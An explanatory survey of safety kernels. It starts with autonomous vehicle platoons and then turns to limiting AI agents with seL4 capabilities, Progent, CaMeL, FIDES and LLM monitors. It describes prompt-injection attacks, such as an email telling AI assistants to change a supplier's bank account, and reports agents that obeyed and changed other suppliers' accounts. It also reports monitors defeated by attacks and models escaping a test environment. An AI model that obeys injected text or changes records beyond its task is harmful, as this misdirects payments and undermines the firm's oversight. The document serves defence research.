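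False messages are more serious. The proof assumes that every message comes from a member and that nobody, including the cars that relay it, has altered it. Choosing the lowest reported level gives some protection, since one honest car with poor data can make everyone more careful. It doesn't help against a car that reports excellent data and a false position, and a single attacker can also keep a whole platoon autonomous by always reporting "low". Digital signatures would stop outsiders from forging reports and members from altering those they relay, but a member with hijacked software could still sign a false report. The other cars would have to check its claims against their own sensor data.

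The kernel also depends on each car braking as hard as it reports. If a car reports that it can brake at 5 m/s² but worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 m to stop from 30 m/s instead of 90 m. The extra 22.5 m is more than the 16 m gap. A rule can require a recent brake test, but wet patches on the road change the grip, so a platoon needs to set its agreed braking limit some margin below what its weakest car can do.

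### Other radios and later projects

Le Lann thinks that the radio itself has to change. Existing standards broadcast in all directions over about 300 m, so many cars compete for one channel. In Le Lann's alternative, the cars form a "cohort", numbered from front to back, and each one exchanges messages only with its direct neighbours through narrow antennas with a range of about 30 m. The numbering determines who transmits when, which makes it possible to calculate how long a message takes to reach the whole cohort in the worst case:

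time = 2hθ × (1 + f + (n − 1)/h)

Here n is the number of cars, θ the time needed to send one message, h the largest number of neighbouring cars whose transmissions can interfere, and f the number of failed transmissions. With five cars, θ = 1 ms and h = 4, a message takes 16 ms if no transmissions fail and 48 ms if four fail. At 50 m/s, the cars travel 2.4 m in 48 ms. Reaching agreement takes up to 96 ms, in which time they travel 4.8 m.

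Le Lann also argues that safety standards should limit the distance that cars travel while they coordinate, rather than the time, because the distance a car covers in 100 ms depends on its speed. The proposed limit for reaching agreement is twice the combined length of a small car and its gap, or about 14 m. A car covers 15.6 m in two of Morales-Ponce's rounds, which would slightly exceed this limit.

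These time limits assume that no link loses more than a set number of messages in a row, so they do not contradict the impossibility theorem. If a link exceeds that number, the cohort splits, and the car behind the failed link slows down until it has a safe gap. Cars using Le Lann's faster radio therefore still need a way to drive without it, and the transition requires the same care. The figures come from calculations for antennas and protocols that existing standards do not include.

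Faster radio would also help KARYON's approach. Morales-Ponce and colleagues mention direct links between devices with delays of around 10 ms. If clocks were still within 5 ms of each other, a round could be as short as 20 ms, with half of that time needed to allow for clock differences. A car at 30 m/s travels 0.6 m in 20 ms.

KARYON did not produce a commercial system. CORDIS lists the aerospace companies GMV and Embraer among those expected to use the results, but Casimiro said after the project that the technology was not yet mature enough for a final product. The team was talking to car manufacturers about a follow-up that would bring it close to one. A car also gains nothing from cooperative mode if the cars around it have no radio. Le Lann wrote in 2017 that new American cars would have to carry radios from 2020, but that did not happen.

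Later European projects have taken up parts of the problem. KoSi, a three-year German project on cooperative autonomous driving with safety guarantees, used two full-size test vehicles, one from the research institute fortiss and one from the Technical University of Munich. SELFY, an EU project, dropped the assumption that all messages are truthful. Its tools look for attacks on connected vehicles and help the vehicles recover, and they include a fallback for finding a vehicle's position when the usual source is unreliable. CORDIS reports that the tools detected over 90% of vulnerabilities and mitigated over 75%. An attacker can look for the cases that the tools miss, so a platoon would still need a safe autonomous mode and a kernel that can switch to it without relying on those tools.

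## Limiting what an AI agent can reach

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as one that reads email or pays a bill. Software called the runtime sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call. The runtime runs the requested tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

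All of this reaches the model as text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and the model may follow them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private emails and send them to the attacker. If the assistant follows them, it is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file.

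Developers train models to resist such attacks, with uneven results. In October 2026, *INFUSE* measured an average success rate of 19.6% across many models, and newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 followed injected instructions more than three times as often as the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Resistance also depends on what the attacker wants. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained specifically to resist injection. With three attempts per case, standard attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time, while attacks that asked for a wrong answer resembling the right one, such as an announcement with the wrong starting time, succeeded 36.7% of the time.

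A designer therefore has to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, as the organisers of the HACMS tests assumed that attackers would take over the camera software. The remaining defence is to limit what the agent can do, but the software that enforces the limit can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment because of a flaw in the software meant to contain them.

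### A team of agents on seL4

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a system in which a microkernel enforces limits on what AI agents can reach. In the example, a team of five agents pays a small firm's suppliers. A coordinator takes the user's request and divides the work. The email agent reads messages from suppliers, and the invoice agent compares their invoices with the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent approves payments, and the payment agent makes them. The team has five tools: the inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a ledger of who did what, and the bank.

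Agent software usually runs all agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who hijacks one agent gets the powers of all of them. In Alhindi's system, each agent and each tool has its own protection domain, a program with a separate address space and capability table.

An agent can call a tool only through a channel, and it needs a capability to use that channel. The email agent has a single channel, to the inbox. If it tries to follow an instruction in an email to pay someone, the kernel refuses any call to the bank. The bank has a separate channel for each of its four functions: approving a payment, making a payment, adding a payee and reading the bank's status. The approval agent cannot make payments and the payment agent cannot approve them, so a payment requires both agents.

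Tools also need to identify which agent is calling. Each channel's capability contains a badge, a number that the kernel passes to the tool with every call and that the caller cannot change. If a hijacked payment agent claims to be the approval agent, the bank still receives the payment agent's badge.

A tool call blocks the caller until the tool replies. An agent may need several minutes to finish a task, so agents instead exchange tasks and replies through pairs of shared memory regions. In each region, one agent can write and the other can only read. An agent that writes to the wrong region triggers a hardware fault, and the kernel stops it.

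Each agent also has a budget of 20 milliseconds of processor time per period. Any tool it calls runs on the same budget, so the agent cannot use up another agent's time. The budget does not limit how often an agent queries the language model, which runs on a remote computer, and each query may cost money.

A supervisor program can stop any agent without disturbing the rest, and it leaves an agent stopped after a fault. The coordinator can also signal the supervisor to stop an agent. This is a safeguard, but a coordinator that follows injected instructions could use it to shut down agents that are working properly.

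The designer lists the agents, tools and permitted connections in a short policy file, and a generator builds the complete system from it. The payment team becomes 22 protection domains, half of them for drivers and networking, with 43 channels and 74 memory regions. As in a separation kernel, the arrangement cannot change after start-up. A full listing of the system's capabilities has 60,207 lines, so in practice a program has to check it.

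### When safe agents form an unsafe team

Meta's Rule of Two is a guideline for limiting the damage from prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- **U:** it reads untrusted input.
- **P:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta warns that following the rule is not enough, partly because people may approve requests without reading them.

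Every agent in the payment team follows the rule when considered alone:

| Agent | What it can do | How a supplier's text can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read supplier email (U) | Directly |
| Invoice | Read records (P), write to the ledger (C) | From the email agent |
| Coordinator | Read bank status (P), add payees, stop agents, write to the ledger (C) | From the invoice agent |
| Approval | Read records (P), approve payments, write to the ledger (C) | Through the ledger |
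| Payment | Read bank status (P), make payments, write to the ledger (C) | Through the ledger |

The last column shows why the team as a whole breaks the rule. An instruction in an email can travel from agent to agent until it reaches one that can act on it.

Alhindi finds such paths automatically. A program draws an arrow from agent x to agent y if x can write to memory that y reads, or to a tool that y reads. Let F(a) be the set of functions that agent a can call. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along the arrows, including those that read it directly, and R(P) the corresponding set for private data. The team breaks the rule if

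∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) includes a function of type C

Untrusted text and private data can both reach four of the five agents, and each of those four can change something. The email agent does not meet this condition because it cannot change anything.

The arrows come from the same specification that the kernel enforces, so no agent can use a channel or memory region that the analysis has missed. But the designer assigns the labels U, P and C, and if they forget to mark a source as untrusted, the program will not detect the mistake. The check also finds only possible paths and does not estimate how likely a model is to pass an instruction along one.

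Alhindi sent the team a malicious email that appeared to come from a regular supplier and contained a genuine invoice. The email gave a new bank account for the supplier and included instructions for AI assistants to update the bank's records before approving the invoice. Alhindi then tested a redesigned team, in which a small program without a language model replaced the email agent. This extractor reads each email and returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier.

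| Outcome in 40 runs | Original team | Redesigned team |
|---|---|---|
| Note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| Coordinator changed a supplier's account | 7 | 0 |
| Team paid the attacker | 0 | 0 |

The original team made no wrong payments because it had approved each invoice with the old account details before the change. But the attacker's account stayed in the records, so the next payment would go to it. In one run, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers, whose emails were legitimate.

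Zero changes in 40 runs is, by itself, compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The better evidence for the redesign is that the note has no path to any model. The extractor does the same job as the "censor" in Rushby's encryption device, a component that let through only packet headers that looked legitimate. Like the censor, the extractor has to be strict, because a supplier's name could otherwise contain a sentence of instructions. It cannot stop an attacker from sending a false total, so the invoice agent has to catch that by checking it against the order.

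This solution suits a task that needs only four fields, but an agent that summarises complaints has to read what customers wrote. The designer must instead remove the agent's access to private data, its power to act, or its connections to agents that have either. The designer can then use the graph to check whether the change has removed the risk.

### Testing the limits with AgentDojo

Alhindi also used AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues that gives an agent office tasks in a simulated world. It hides an attacker's instruction in the data that the tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the hidden instruction. Alhindi used two of the four task sets, banking and the messaging service Slack. They contain 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one, and the agent attempted each three times.

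The agent ran in a protection domain on seL4, while the simulated world ran on the host computer. The agent had a channel for every function in one configuration, and only for the functions its current task required in the other. The model received the full list of functions in both configurations, so it could still try to call one for which the agent had no channel.

In another test, a script replaced the model to represent an attacker running their own code inside the agent. The script did the user's task and then made every call the attack needed.

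| | Channels for every function | Channels for the task's functions only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded against the model | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the attacker's script | 248 of 249 | 67 of 249 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Removing unneeded channels reduced successful attacks. Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks succeeded 52% of the time against the same agent on the host. During the attacks, the model tried 2,095 calls to functions it had no access to, and the kernel blocked all of them.

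The 7% is low partly because the model doesn't always follow the attacker's instructions. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with every function available, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call they needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the instruction that time. The script always follows the instructions, so its 27% success rate is the better estimate of what a determined attacker could do. The kernel blocked the other 181 of the script's 248 attacks.

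Every attack that got through used only functions that the user's task required. About half of the successful attacks on the model used the function for sending money. An agent needs this function to pay a bill, but the capability for it does not restrict who receives the payment.

Alhindi reports no significant loss in completed tasks, although the completion rate fell from 68% to 58%. The test's 37 tasks are too few to detect a modest loss reliably, and a fall of that size would matter to users if it were real. Part of the fall may come from the test's design, since a model that can see a function it can't use may waste effort trying to call it.

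An ordinary software filter has achieved a similar reduction. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, then withheld the rest. Attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time. The model and the mix of tasks were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from withholding tools, regardless of the mechanism used. The kernel matters when the attacker controls the agent's code, because the attacker can then switch off a filter that runs in the same process as the agent.

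### How far the results carry over

All of Alhindi's agents used one older model, GPT-4o-mini. *INFUSE* found it to be among the models most vulnerable to injection, with attacks succeeding 33.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a more resistant model, fewer attacks would succeed, so the limits would have less to prevent. The test with the script doesn't depend on the model.

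Models that better resist attacks may also fail in a way that these limits cannot catch. Gong and colleagues designed attacks to resemble the user's task, and these succeeded more often than standard attacks against all seven models they tested, including when the models worked as agents. An attack that changes a meeting time in an otherwise correct announcement needs no extra function, so the kernel would not block it.

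The permissions were close to ideal because Alhindi took them from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list exactly the functions each task requires. A real designer has to choose permissions before knowing what users will ask for, and will usually grant more. In the payment team, for example, the coordinator can always add payees, even when the user only wants to know whether the firm has paid a supplier.

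seL4's proofs do not cover the system that Alhindi tested. It ran on an emulated 64-bit Arm computer, in a debug build of the kernel with time budgets, and Proofcraft has so far verified that version of the kernel only for RISC-V. The code that sets up the protection domains is not yet verified either.

The trusted computing base also extends well beyond the kernel. It includes the tools, drivers, supervisor and generator, as well as a relay on the host computer that passes every conversation to the language model and stores the password for that service. The emulator controls which network addresses the agents can reach. For the AgentDojo tests, the host also had to check a signed ticket from seL4 before running each function. Alhindi suggests moving the relay into a virtual machine on seL4, which would put network access under the kernel's control too.

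A fixed configuration rules out agents that create other agents as they work. seL4 could grant and revoke capabilities while the system runs, but the analysis would then have to cover every change. Most existing agent software would also need a Linux virtual machine, because a protection domain does not provide the services this software needs.

### Other systems that use the word "kernel"

Several other groups borrowed ideas from operating systems. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four existing agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed a new design in *AgentKernel*. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese company Tencent, proposed another in *AgenticOS*.

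| System | What has to work correctly | What the researchers measured | What "kernel" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi's agents on seL4 | Kernel, tools, drivers, supervisor, generator, relay | Attacks and completed tasks | About 10,000 lines of code, proved correct in other configurations |
| The four agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked | The agent's whole runtime, plus any sandbox around it | 16 kinds of attack | An analogy for the runtime |
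| AgentKernel | Identity registry, key-holding service, adapters, AI classifiers, Linux | Nothing yet | A layer that every request should pass through |
| AgenticOS | A small kernel and three larger components | Nothing | Small, verifiable code that nobody has written |

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls, and the runtime to the kernel. The four agents they attacked run on a user's computer, with access to files, email and other accounts. Some attacks came from people who were allowed to chat with the agent, and others from malicious "skills", which are add-ons that may include programs. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

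OpenClaw, the most popular of the four systems, was vulnerable to all 16 attacks. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container, was vulnerable to 11. IronClaw, whose developers prioritized security, was vulnerable to 7 of the 12 that applied to it. Nanobot was vulnerable to 7 of the 15 that applied to it, with a sandbox turned on, which is off by default. None of the four stopped an attacker from reading another user's data or making the agent send messages to strangers.

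The choice of model affected these results. Pirch and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3.5, for the main tests. When they repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, without adapting them to the new model, only 5 of the 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, and 6 still succeeded against IronClaw. A more careful model helps, but some weaknesses remain whichever model the agent uses.

Nanobot's main loop has fewer than 6,000 lines, fewer than seL4, but it isn't a microkernel in any useful sense because it doesn't separate privileges. In all four agents, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes input. Pirch and colleagues observe that moving functions out of the core helps only if those functions lose privileges. HongMeng's designers faced the same issue when they moved services back into privileged mode for speed.

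AgentKernel comes closer to a reference monitor. An agent would reach its model, tools and stored data only through three adapters, which check each request. It would have only the permissions that the developer, the operator and the current situation all allow, and it could not give an agent it creates any permissions it lacks itself. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel would give Linux a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use, and Linux would stop any process that went beyond the list. This would limit a malicious tool even if the earlier checks had approved it.

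The design does not fully meet the three requirements that Anderson's panel set in 1972. Its checks should always be invoked, but an agent can bypass them unless the operator removes every other route to the model, tools and data, such as a password left in a file. The design is also too large to analyse completely. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that its trusted computing base is large, and it includes two language models that judge whether an input or an action looks safe. An attacker who can write text that misleads the agent may be able to mislead these models too. Protection from tampering depends on all of Linux's privileged code. Zou and colleagues have not yet published tests of AgentKernel's security or speed.

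AgenticOS, as proposed, has a kernel in the strict sense. Its "Ghost Kernel" would only allocate memory, schedule processor time, and record which software is running in each isolated compartment. Agents would have no general way to open files or network connections. They could make only specific requests, such as fetching a document from an approved website, and only if they had declared the need before starting.

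A component outside the Ghost Kernel, called the Logic Shutter, would decide whether each of these requests matches the agent's declaration. Another would build the set of requests available to each agent, and a gateway would hold the passwords and communicate with the outside world. As with Rushby's separation kernel, the security policy lies outside the kernel, so a mistake in the Logic Shutter could let an agent send out private data even if the kernel were perfect. Zhao and colleagues accept that the Logic Shutter would be more complex than the kernel and suggest splitting it into isolated parts, each small enough to check. A kernel like seL4 could probably do the Ghost Kernel's job already, but nothing comparable to the Logic Shutter has been proved correct.

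## Judging what an AI agent does with the access it has

An agent allowed to pay suppliers can pay the wrong one, as happened in about half of the attacks that got past seL4's limits. Alhindi points out that capability checks also won't detect when the approval agent approves a false invoice. Preventing such errors requires checking the content of each call before it takes effect, much as a safety kernel checks a motor command.

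### Which payment rules a kernel can enforce

Rushby concluded that a kernel can rule out certain faults of commission, provided that it controls every variable in the rule and that nothing outside it can make the rule false. Suppose a small program holds a firm's bank password, so that every payment has to pass through it. Some rules meet Rushby's conditions and others don't:

| Rule | Enforceable? | Reason |
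|---|---|---|
| The payee is on the approved list | Yes | Only the kernel can change the list |
| A payment is at most £5,000 | Yes | The amount is part of the request |
| Payments total at most £20,000 a day | Yes | The kernel keeps the running total |
| The invoice matches an order and a receipt | Partly | Other people and programs write those records |
| The invoice is genuine | No | The facts lie outside the computer |
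| The firm pays every genuine invoice on time | No | The rule requires an action |

The first rule is easy to get wrong. If a kernel had checked payments against a list of supplier accounts that the coordinator in Alhindi's team could change, it would have approved the next payment to the attacker. Changes to the list therefore need a separate route, such as having an employee phone the supplier to confirm them, using a number already on file.

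The daily total matters because a limit on single payments does not stop a hijacked agent from making a hundred of them.

Matching an invoice to an order and a receipt is the closest the kernel can get to checking that the invoice is genuine. These records have the same role as the altimeter in the drone example. The kernel can guarantee that it pays only invoices that match the records, but the firm needs a separate argument that the records are true, and that argument depends on the staff who order and receive the goods.

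An ordinary operating-system kernel is poorly suited to enforcing any of these rules, because it handles files, processes and network connections. Zou and colleagues observe that an instruction hidden in a tool's result is well-formed data that violates no system-call policy. The check has to be between the agent and its tools, where a request still specifies a payee and an amount.

### Rules on arguments

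*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts a check in this position. A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool under conditions on their arguments, and specifies what happens if a call is blocked. A rule for the payment agent might allow `send_money` only when the recipient is on a given list and the amount is at most 5,000. Progent decides whether to allow each call without using a language model. It applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

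The right rules depend on the task, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Sometimes the request does not contain enough information. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The policy-writing model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.
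3. The agent learns that the Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes allowing messages only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes permission to send email.

Progent can detect that the second and fourth steps both add permissions, but not that only the second is legitimate. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. An automatic solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy P′ allows no calls that P did not. If so, Progent applies the change at once. Otherwise, someone must approve it.

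On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, a simulated user approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. The first policy alone, without updates, cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from limits set before the agent had read anything an attacker could have written. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

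*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the concerns that Progent's hand-written policies are error-prone and that malicious tool results could loosen its rules during an update. The solver in the current version largely addresses the second concern, though text that misleads the model may also mislead the person who approves a change. Automatic narrowing has a smaller weakness. If an attacker controlled the page that gives the user's Slack name, the model might restrict messages to the attacker's name. Progent would apply this restriction without asking for approval, because the earlier policy allowed any recipient.

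Shi and colleagues accept that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. An attacker might persuade a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products, or send the payment team an inflated invoice for £4,900.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) prevents untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two language models. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to do the task. The second model reads untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

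If the user asks the agent to pay today's invoice from a supplier, the program might find the email, have the second model extract the account number and amount, and call the payment function. A hidden instruction to change the bank password has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But the email can still contain a false account number, and the program would then run as planned and pay the attacker. CaMeL therefore also needs a policy on data, for example that a payee's account number may not come from an email.

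Peters-Gill and colleagues switched such policies off, so their results measure only the benefit of a fixed plan. They adapted AgentDojo to teams in which a coordinating agent delegates to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without CaMeL. The researchers warn against reading much into this, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested.

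CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, because the planning model has to write code for data it has not seen. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, the completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a worse trade-off on newly written attack cases, where CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but the agent using it completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

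The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the team tests all exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's plan did not change, but it included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address, even though every agent was running CaMeL correctly.

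Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by separating instructions from data whenever one agent calls another. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model cannot see the data. None of the 4,745 attacks succeeded against this version, but its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. In the payment team, it would prevent text in a supplier's email from becoming new instructions to the coordinator. A false account number could still get through as data unless a policy blocked it.

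### Labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data takes on the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is.

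FIDES uses these labels to enforce two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

Under the first rule, an agent that read one untrusted email would soon be unable to do anything useful. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables, which the agent can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. If the agent needs to know something about the contents, such as whether an email requests a meeting, it can query an isolated model that may answer only in a fixed form. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it. The agent can also open the variable and read everything, but it then loses permission for consequential actions.

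In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers excluded after inspecting them. Without an attack, the agents completed the following shares of their tasks:

| Type of task | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
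| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A better model recovers some of the loss, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The banking losses are harder to avoid because many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES blocks the payment. The rule is meant to block such payments, but a firm would also want the agent to pay bills that outsiders have written.

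Labels record where data came from, not how well the agent reasoned. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the untrusted description, and changed the password. This broke no rule, and it wouldn't have broken one even if the transaction had been the user's rent.

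### Halting, undoing and asking a person

When a vehicle's safety kernel rejects a command, a simple, proven controller can take over. No program that simple can finish an office task, so an AI agent needs other fallbacks, though it usually has more time to respond than a vehicle does.

Halting is often enough, since a payment agent that stops for an hour may incur a late fee, whereas a drone that stops its motors falls. But an agent that halts halfway through a task can cause problems, for instance if it has cancelled one hotel and not yet booked another. Progent can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message and let the agent continue. It normally returns an error, which lets the agent finish the harmless parts of its task but also lets a misled agent try other routes to the same goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026)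 found that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting blocked actions without making progress. It would be sensible to add a limit on the number of refusals before the agent must halt.

Undoing an action is the closest equivalent to recovery in the Simplex architecture. In Alhindi's payment team, restoring the supplier's old account number before the next payment would have reversed the harm. A kernel could save the old value before each change and let the agent make reversible changes without asking. It could also delay some actions, such as payments, so that the firm has time to cancel them. The delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. Nobody can recall a confidential email once a stranger has read it, so actions like sending one need a check beforehand.

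For now, that check often means asking a person, which takes their attention. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, counted how often different agents would need approval on the AgentDojo benchmark. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. An agent that used labels to ask only when an action would break a rule needed 32, and FIDES needed 19.

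Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the model the rules so that it can plan around them. It completed 59% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asks. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. One careless approval could let a hidden instruction influence everything that follows, so approving data suits short texts that a person will actually read.

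These figures count requests for approval and do not measure how well people judge them. The researchers assumed that a person would stop every malicious action. They also note that frequent requests cause "confirmation fatigue", in which people approve without reading. Fewer requests should therefore lead people to judge each one more carefully, but only a test with real users could show by how much.

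### Permissions that follow the evidence

The cars in the KARYON project moved between levels of service as the evidence about their sensors and radio changed. Similarly, FIDES withdraws permission for consequential actions from an agent that has read untrusted data. Progent can also narrow permissions automatically, but requires approval to widen them. FIDES and Progent both respond to the current task and data, not to the agent's past reliability.

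A firm could tie the payment limit to the agent's record, but a useful record takes a long time to build. After 300 error-free payments, the firm could be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than about one error in 100, if the payments were independent and representative. Showing fewer than one error in 1,000 would take about 3,000 error-free payments, or five years at 50 a month. Replacing the model would make the old record much weaker evidence.

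The record would also provide little evidence about attacks. A fraudulent supplier could send honest invoices until the limit rose and then send a false one. A good record could justify larger payments to long-standing suppliers, but not permission to add new ones.

Lowering permissions takes less evidence than raising them. One attempt to pay an unknown account might be reason enough to restrict the agent to read-only access until a person investigates. An attacker could provoke such an attempt in order to delay a firm's payments, but for most firms a delay would be better than a theft.

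### Language models as monitors

Unlike a payee list, another language model could try to judge whether an invoice is genuine, for example by comparing its wording with earlier invoices or noticing that a request for a new bank account is unusual. But a kernel is trustworthy because it is small, whereas a language model has billions of parameters and nobody can analyse its behaviour completely. The model also has to read the attacker's text to judge the invoice, and Pirch and colleagues note that later text can override security guidance that only the model enforces.

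Tests of such monitors give mixed results. *The Devil is in the Context* tests PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injected instructions. With PromptArmor, the agent completed 90% of its tasks, over three times as many as with CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL, but that difference may be only two attacks, because the published percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. Shi and colleagues found that, on AgentDojo, three detectors trained to recognise injections missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

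Testing a monitor on a fixed set of attacks also cannot show how well it would resist an attacker who studies it. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which attacks defeated a combination of two trained defences every time, and 12 more defences with similar ease. CaMeL's fixed plan does not depend on recognising an attack, so better-disguised text does not weaken it in the same way.

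The safest way to use a model as a monitor is to let it block actions the kernel would allow, but never let it allow actions the kernel would block. An attacker who fools the monitor is then still limited by the payee list and the spending limit. The firm cannot calculate the added protection by multiplying failure rates, because Littlewood and Rushby's rule applies only when one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect. A program that checks a payee list could be that simple, but a language model could not.

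### The case for guaranteed safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue, in Alhindi's summary, that control over capable AI systems should rest on proven guarantees, because testing a limit against known attacks reveals little about the attacks a more capable model may find. This is a strong argument for verified kernels. If seL4 runs in a verified configuration, its limits on an agent's memory and tools hold however clever the agent becomes. It is harder to prove anything about the effects of the agent's permitted actions.

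Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to do this with a programme called Safeguarded AI, under David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

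To guarantee that an action is safe, a gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of what the action will do, a definition of safe outcomes, and a proof that the outcomes the model predicts meet that definition. Even a valid proof does not guarantee safety if the model or the definition is wrong.

Sceptics can reasonably doubt that anyone could write adequate models and definitions for the open world. ARIA's two examples, power grids and clinical trials, differ greatly in how predictable they are. Engineers have equations for the currents in a grid and agreed limits for them, although storms and faulty equipment can make predictions wrong. Clinical trials are run because nobody yet knows how patients will respond. An office agent could do harm by paying a fraudster, misleading a customer or revealing a secret by implication, and no list of such harms would be complete.

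A proof does not need to describe every harm if it shows that the agent's means of causing harm are limited. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers cannot pay an unknown fraudster, whatever trick the fraudster uses. But strict limits also prevent useful work, as the results for CaMeL and FIDES show.

A gatekeeper can also use cautious ranges in place of exact predictions, and switch to a fallback when measurements fall outside them. This suits a power grid, whose operators could return to conventional controls. It helps an office agent much less, because its fallbacks of halting, undoing an action and asking a person do not cover every case.

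A third possibility is for AI to write the models and definitions itself. That would save labour, but people would still have to check that a definition of harm matches what they care about, which a proof checker cannot do for them.

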